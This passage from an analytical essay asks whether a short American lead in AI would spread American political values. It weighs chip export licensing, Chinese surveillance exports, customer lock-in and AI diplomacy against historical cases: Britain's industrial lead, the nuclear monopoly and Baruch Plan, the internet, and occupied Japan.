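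Washington gains leverage over Qatar because it can refuse later licences. It has used the same leverage elsewhere in ways that may deter customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on chip exports, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), may require a local company in Jakarta to get a licence that its American competitor doesn't need. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or other penalties under the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement too, with an exception for preapproved companies.

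Chinese companies are expanding in the same markets. Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are offering more AI services through their foreign clouds, particularly in emerging economies. Graylin expects China eventually to sell complete systems built on its own chips. For now, China has few chips to spare because its own laboratories need them. This shortage slows its spread abroad in data centres, but not in open models.

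### Surveillance systems

Chinese surveillance exports don't depend on frontier AI, since police forces were using face recognition cameras years before ChatGPT. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that at least 75 of the 176 countries he studied used AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of the advanced democracies used such systems, so buying one doesn't by itself make a government authoritarian.

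A supplier's staff can matter as much as its equipment. In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials access the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it.

The most relevant statistical evidence is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Neither AI imports from the United States nor imports of other advanced technologies from China showed this bias towards autocracies. The purchases of Chinese surveillance AI also coincided with a decline in the importing countries' political institutions.

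This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline. A government frightened by protests might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, and might have weakened the courts anyway. The timing suggests that governments import these systems for purposes they already have. If so, China is helping authoritarian governments survive rather than persuading free countries to become authoritarian.

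Even so, surveillance may be the channel with the most lasting political effects. Cameras and police databases could help a government stay in power for another ten years, whether China's chatbots are six months or two years behind American ones.

### Whether early customers stay

A customer gains by switching suppliers if the yearly saving s, multiplied by the number of years T over which it will benefit, exceeds the one-off cost c of the move:

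s × T > c.

If a company spends $100,000 a year on access to an American model and could get a Chinese one for a tenth of the price, spending $20,000 to test and adapt its software would pay for itself in less than three months. A ministry that has built a data centre and trained its staff to use it might save $5 million a year with a rival system but have to spend $30 million to move. It would need six years to recover that cost, so it would probably wait until its equipment wore out and then choose again.

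Arbel and Tokson mainly have the first kind of customer in mind. They argue that AI products have few network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as the telephone did. A chatbot works just as well if its user's friends use a different one. Many users treat models as interchangeable and switch when a rival is cheaper or more convenient. They also cite a memo by a senior Google engineer, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", which argues that neither company has a strong defence against competition.

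They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides, and that companies might still keep customers through lower cost, greater speed or better abilities. The favourite model on Cursor changes monthly, which supports their view, but Cursor lets users pick a model from a list. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records can't switch as easily.

JPMorganChase argues for lock-in, concluding that China is gaining ground in exactly the areas that are "hardest to reverse". It includes standards and ecosystem influence among the gains from China's open models. JPMorganChase bases its scorecard on qualitative judgements and doesn't estimate how long customers stay. But it is reasonable to expect infrastructure to keep customers for years, far longer than the present lag between the two countries' models.

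Spreading values this way is difficult because customers can change models without changing infrastructure. Most Chinese models are designed to run on Nvidia chips, as Graylin points out, so a data centre full of American hardware can run Qwen. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 on their clouds within two weeks of its release. Models are the part of the system that can express political opinions, but they are also the easiest part to replace, and customers stay longest with their suppliers of chips and servers. Surveillance systems are the main exception, because the equipment itself makes a particular way of governing easier.

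### Standards and diplomacy

Technical standards can last much longer than any product. They specify, for instance, how a camera system must store and exchange images of faces. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for face recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Such standards usually take about two years to draft and adopt, and developing countries often make them national policy. A company can take part without the best language model, but it needs engineers who will attend the meetings and products that others want to connect to.

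Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set the norms for AI. The period after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 is a rough test of this claim, because Chinese developers took 14 months to catch up. A few weeks before the release, the United States had announced a declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 countries had endorsed by late 2024. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote.

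A lead of a year or two is therefore enough to get many governments to sign a statement. But all three documents are non-binding, and China did not endorse the military declaration. The 2024 US election then did more to weaken these norms than China's progress did. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office in January 2025, and the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit the following month.

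China, meanwhile, has won diplomatic support while trailing the United States in AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed alongside its governance plan in July 2025, had 29 signatories a year later. It is not yet clear whether the organisation will produce rules that anyone follows. But Beijing did not need the best models to promise that each country could fit AI to its own politics.

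The closeness of the competition may have helped the two countries negotiate. In September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The talks cover the technology's risks and benefits, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Business Standard, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*).

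Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. If Bessent's version is accurate, the two governments reached one of their most important understandings on AI while Chinese models were only months behind American ones, and neither had to accept the other's political values.

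Anthropic's claim is stronger where the United States controls something that other countries can't get elsewhere. Qatar has to accept American security rules because China can't supply 300,000 comparable chips. Such rules can last as long as the chip advantage, which may be years. After that, they would be harder to enforce unless customers had come to want them for their own reasons.

### Countries that want neither

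Some governments don't want to depend on either country. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that middle powers will try to build AI outside the rivalry, at the risk of getting caught in it. The German model Teuken is a small example of such an effort. Full independence is expensive because a country would need its own chips and data centres as well as its own model. It would also have to persuade its companies and citizens to use that model when better or cheaper foreign ones were available.

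Mixing suppliers costs much less. A government can run an adapted Chinese model on American chips in its own data centre and let its citizens use ChatGPT on their phones. Chan notes that many users already rely on both countries, choosing American models for performance and Chinese ones for price. Every new American licence requirement makes a second supplier more attractive, as would any sign that Beijing was using its exports to apply pressure.

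If a government has decided not to depend on any one country's AI, its people would encounter American, Chinese and local norms at the same time, so no single set would have the years of uncontested use it might need to take hold. A longer American lead wouldn't necessarily change this, because it would make American models more useful but also make dependence on them look riskier to that government.

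## What earlier technological leads did for the leader's values

The American lead in AI hasn't ended, so its lasting effects are unknown, and both sides argue from history. People who expect values to follow technology often cite Victorian Britain. Drexel and Graylin both point out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The internet and the American occupation of Japan are at least as relevant. The useful questions in each case are how long the lead lasted, what spread abroad and how, and what remained after rivals caught up.

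### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead lasted from less than 40 years to more than a century, depending on the measure. Its share of world manufacturing only just passed China's in 1860 (19.9% against 19.7%), and the United States was ahead by 1900, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Britain led for much longer in output per head. In figures by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Macmillan also reprints, it was barely ahead of Belgium in 1750 but well ahead by 1800, and the United States didn't overtake it until after 1900.

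In 1870, Britain had a higher income per head than the United States and every other European country, and only Australia was richer, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). The United States had overtaken Britain by the start of the twentieth century, according to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022). But American industry already produced 50% more per worker than British industry in 1870, according to Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain*.

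| Measure | Britain moves ahead | United States moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per head | By 1750, narrowly | Between 1900 and 1913 |
| Total manufacturing output | About 1860 | Between 1880 and 1900 |
| Income per head | Before 1870 | About 1900 |
| Output per industrial worker | Unclear | Before 1870 |

The historian Robert Allen, as Broadberry describes, explains Britain's long lead by the kind of machines it built. They saved labour and burned coal, which paid off in a country with high wages and cheap coal. Elsewhere they often cost more than they saved, until engineers adapted them. Secrecy doesn't explain the long lead, because smugglers and emigrants took the designs abroad even though Britain banned the export of many machines until 1843.

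British law, language and parliamentary government spread widely in this period, but mostly not to the countries that copied British industry. Germany's industrial output per head rose from 8 to 85 between 1750 and 1913 on Bairoch's index (Britain in 1900 is 100), but Germany did not adopt the British system of government, and its chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament. India's industrial output per head fell from 7 to 2 over the same years, while its British rulers set up English courts and universities that taught in English.

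The timing also suggests that Britain's values spread mainly through empire and settlement. English colonists had taken the common law to North America in the seventeenth century, and the East India Company was collecting Bengal's taxes by 1765, before steam power had changed much. In the settler colonies, Britain didn't need to persuade anyone, because the settlers brought its values with them. Wilson Quarterly's *Why England Slipped* says that mid-Victorian Britain, with a few exceptions, ruled its empire without having to fight, though the Indian rebellion of 1857 was a very large exception.

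Industry still helped, because steamships, railways and the telegraph made a distant empire cheaper to run, and factories helped pay for the navy. Without them, Britain might have ruled fewer people for less time. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who wrote an influential recent book on technology and great powers, says in a podcast transcript from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his work explains how technology made Britain the economic leader, not why it became a great power in general.

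The spread of free trade is a better test of what leadership does without conquest. Britain's success made the policy attractive, and in 1860 France signed a treaty with Britain lowering tariffs. Other European countries followed with their own treaties. But free trade began to retreat before Britain's lead had ended. Germany raised its tariffs again in 1879, when Britain was still the world's largest manufacturer, and France did so in 1892.

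The institutions Britain spread through its empire lasted longer, partly because British control outlasted Britain's industrial lead. Britain ruled India until 1947, about half a century after the United States overtook Britain in manufacturing. Canada, Australia and India still have parliaments on the British model. But in other colonies, even direct rule had less lasting influence. Ghana became a one-party state seven years after independence, and Nigeria's army overthrew its parliamentary government just over five years after independence.

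### Wide adoption and being first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding uses Britain to argue that a country gains more from using a new technology widely than from inventing it. The usual theory, which he calls the leading-sector account, is that countries rise by dominating a few new industries. Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which have uses across the economy, keep improving and make other inventions more useful. They take decades to raise productivity because thousands of firms first have to reorganise their work and find people with the right skills. The advantage therefore goes to the country that trains the largest number of competent engineers, even if the best inventors live elsewhere.

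The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a favourable review, sets out his three main cases:

- Britain, about 1780 to 1840: productivity and industrial output took off only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny, as factories and machinery spread through many industries.
- The United States, 1870 to 1914: Germany excelled in chemicals, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely.
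- Japan in the 1980s: Japanese firms led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but Americans put computers to use across more of the economy, and Japan never overtook them.

If Ding is right, reaching a new level of AI eight months before a rival has little effect on national power. This supports the reply that leads are too short. But his view also weakens that reply, because one country could get far more out of AI over 20 years even if the two stayed within months of each other at the frontier. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to do this because its AI and software engineers work in more parts of the economy. However, his theory covers only economic leadership, and Britain's record suggests that values need some other way to spread.

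*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects several scholars' responses to the book. Daniel Drezner finds Ding's argument persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He also thinks the book leaves out politics, and that few governments will plan for benefits decades away. Ding replies that researchers can partly identify such technologies early, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention them. He adds that leaders can at least use his findings to avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

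Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen criticize Ding for inferring good institutions from good results instead of specifying them beforehand. They note that the countries best at spreading technology don't always become dominant powers. They also ask whether AI might be an exception because it could replace workers quickly and drive its own spread, which would undermine Ding's expectation of a long delay. The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. This is a practical problem for AI because surveys of American and Chinese use badly contradict each other.

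David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it was too small. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, but in 1990 it was about half. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Those two figures can't use the same prices, because a country with half the people and 85% of the income per head would have only a little over 40% of the total output. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests.

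The American case has a problem too. If American industry was already well ahead of British industry in 1870, the later changes Ding describes could have widened the gap but not opened it. Broadberry also finds that the United States overtook Britain in income per head mainly because workers left farming and services improved, and less because of manufacturing. This fits Ding's emphasis on the whole economy but makes machine tools look less important.

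### The nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years.

He underestimated how much the Soviets already had. Scientists around the world knew before the war that a bomb was theoretically possible, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Hiroshima then showed that it worked, much as OpenAI's o1 later showed rivals that reasoning models worked. Stalin ordered a crash programme the same month. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. The Soviet Union also controlled uranium mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia and could assign as many workers as it liked.

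The American nuclear monopoly did not noticeably spread American political values. While it lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and Mao's armies won most of China. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and threatening to use them on a recent ally would have been hard to justify at home. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but democracy there depended more on American aid and troops, and on people who already wanted it.

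The United States tried to turn its nuclear advantage into lasting rules. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own all the material needed for bombs. The committee didn't think inspection alone would work, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the authority was also supposed to do advanced nuclear research itself so that it could recognize new threats.

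Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, made it harder for Stalin to accept. The committee had deliberately avoided the questions of punishment and vetoes. Baruch added penalties for violations and said no country should be able to veto them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could prevent any other state from building one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

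The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first. Ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, made their counter-proposal more credible by adding inspections, according to documents from Stalin's papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Stalin was building a bomb throughout. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

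Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and any of them might have been enough. One cause, which is directly relevant to AI, was that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept permanent limits in exchange for the end of a monopoly that the Soviets expected to end anyway. The sooner a follower expects to catch up, the less it will concede to the leader. This is a problem for Anthropic's hope that democracies could use a lead of 12 to 24 months to set the rules for AI, at least if they want China to follow those rules too.

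The nuclear agreements that lasted all came after the American monopoly ended. President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, followed in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian technology and a commitment to disarmament talks. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI emphasises the later American-Soviet limits on missiles as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate.

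Both this system and the failed Baruch Plan relied on international control of dangerous materials, so the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* is partly right to credit the plan with laying down the system's basic principles. But the IAEA depends on inspection, which the 1946 committee had thought inadequate, and governments still own their nuclear material. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* is more accurate in calling the agency much weaker than what Baruch had proposed.

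Drexel thinks the diplomacy of Atoms for Peace did more than nuclear superiority to win the Cold War. He argues that the program made the United States look responsible and forced the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad. The program also had drawbacks for the United States. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

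The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted mainly because Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear states. Democracies and dictatorships have signed it, and it doesn't require any government to allow free speech. It is good evidence that rivals can build lasting rules after one of them loses its lead, but these rules reflected values the rivals already shared.

### The internet

The American lead in the internet lasted much longer. The US military paid for the research behind the internet's basic protocols, which are the rules computers follow to exchange data, and switched its own network to them in 1983. American companies later dominated web search, social media and smartphone software in most of the world. According to Drexel, the internet's engineers deliberately built libertarian principles into it. It had no central controller, and anyone could join by following the published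 rules.

China connected fully to the internet in 1994. Six years later, President Clinton joked that trying to control it there would be like nailing jelly to a wall. The Chinese government did control it, without replacing its protocols. International traffic passes through a limited number of gateways run by state-controlled companies. Equipment there blocks banned addresses, gives false answers to computers looking up banned sites and breaks connections that contain forbidden terms. Chinese law also makes companies responsible for what their users post, so they employ their own censors.

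The internet's protocols couldn't prevent any of this, because they specify how to address a packet of data and pass it on but can't force a network to deliver it. When China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, domestic services took their place, and the home market was large enough that those companies didn't need users abroad.

The internet's technical standard took hold everywhere and is hard to change because everyone else uses it, but openness depended on governments choosing not to interfere. According to Drexel, Beijing now exports its tools of control to other autocracies. He thinks the outcome might have been different if Washington had used its early influence over China's network and stopped American companies from helping to build it. That might have delayed the censorship, but the Chinese government had strong reasons to develop the equipment itself, so it probably would not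 have given up.

Outside China, American dominance probably did more for free expression. Billions of people can use services that started with fairly permissive American rules, and governments that dislike what appears on them often have to negotiate with a foreign company. The political results have been less impressive. Protesters in Egypt organised partly through Facebook in 2011, but the army returned to power in 2013.

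Unlike an internet protocol, an AI model can express opinions. But a government can block a closed foreign model, as China blocked Facebook, and retrain an open one. China's record with the internet suggests that a large and determined state can adopt most of a rival's technology without its politics. Smaller countries may not have the money or the domestic companies to do the same.

### Japan after 1945

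Japan is the strongest evidence that a short period of superiority can have lasting effects. The American-led occupation lasted from September 1945 to April 1952. In February 1946, General Douglas MacArthur rejected the Japanese government's draft constitution as too conservative, and his staff wrote another in about a week. The Japanese parliament amended it, and it took effect in May 1947, 20 months after the surrender.

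Japan's constitution, adopted under American occupation, made the people sovereign, reduced the emperor to a symbol, guaranteed free expression and equal rights for women, and renounced war. It is still in force more than 70 years after the occupation ended. Kang observes in Drezner and colleagues that even Shinzo Abe, the most dynamic Japanese prime minister in a generation, left the "peace" constitution as it was. Japan also kept it in the 1980s, when its companies were beating American ones in several industries.

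Japan kept its constitution even after American leaders changed their minds about disarming the country. By 1953, the United States wanted a Japanese army to help contain communism, and Vice President Nixon said publicly in Tokyo that disarming Japan had been a mistake. Japan created its Self-Defense Forces the next year, and in 2014 the government reinterpreted the constitution's peace clause to let them help allies under attack. The interpretation of the clause has changed a great deal, but Japanese voters and politicians have kept the text and the democracy that came with it.

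The United States brought its values to Japan through occupation, not through any technology. American industry and weapons helped win the war, and victory gave the occupiers control of the state. They removed about 200,000 people from public life, transferred land from landlords to tenants and had schoolbooks rewritten. They also censored newspapers, although the new constitution banned censorship.

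Conditions in Japan also helped. The country had elected a parliament since 1890 and allowed all men to vote since 1925, and defeat had discredited the generals. The constitution is unusually hard to change because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum.

Control has often failed where such conditions were missing. The United States and its allies spent 20 years in Afghanistan with an overwhelming technological advantage, and the Taliban retook the country within weeks in 2021. The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe for four decades, and its political system there collapsed in little more than two years.

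An ordinary lead in AI wouldn't give a country anything like the powers MacArthur had in Japan. A company that sells a foreign ministry the best model can't dismiss the minister or rewrite the country's laws. A government that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to their sale, but the customer can refuse the deal, which occupied Japan could not do.

A country with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its will on all its rivals, so it could presumably demand political change. Japan's history would then weaken the objection that leads are too short. MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's constitution in about a week, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 didn't end the occupation or undo its reforms. The leader would only have to stay ahead long enough to gain control, which could outlast the lead. But gaining control over a rival with nuclear weapons would be far harder than occupying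 a country that had already surrendered, and keeping control for years might be harder still.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases are a very small sample, and people usually choose them because they already know the outcome. Counterexamples are easy to find. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, and gained prestige but few lasting converts. In the 1980s, people all over the world bought Japanese stereos without noticeably adopting Japanese political values. A fair sample would include many more cases like these, though neither proves that values can't follow technology.

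Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions at the time instead of drawing lessons from the outcome. Their warning applies less to the point about the follower's bargaining position than to the fact that the monopoly lasted four years.

They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Private companies are developing it, the knowledge is more widely held, and rivals would find it harder to verify each other's progress. The first two differences should make AI leads shorter than the nuclear one. Another difference may make an AI lead more valuable. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but nobody has found a similar point at which better AI stops being useful.

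The largest difference is how quickly AI can spread. Steam power took decades, while a foreign company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release. If people adopted the values in a technology as quickly as the technology itself, leads of months might be enough, and the British timetable would be a poor guide. But in these cases, most of the delay came from political and social change. Colonists needed generations to build their own parliaments, and the Japanese needed years of elections, new schools and land reform before they fully accepted the occupation's rules as their own. Faster adoption of AI may not shorten those steps very much.
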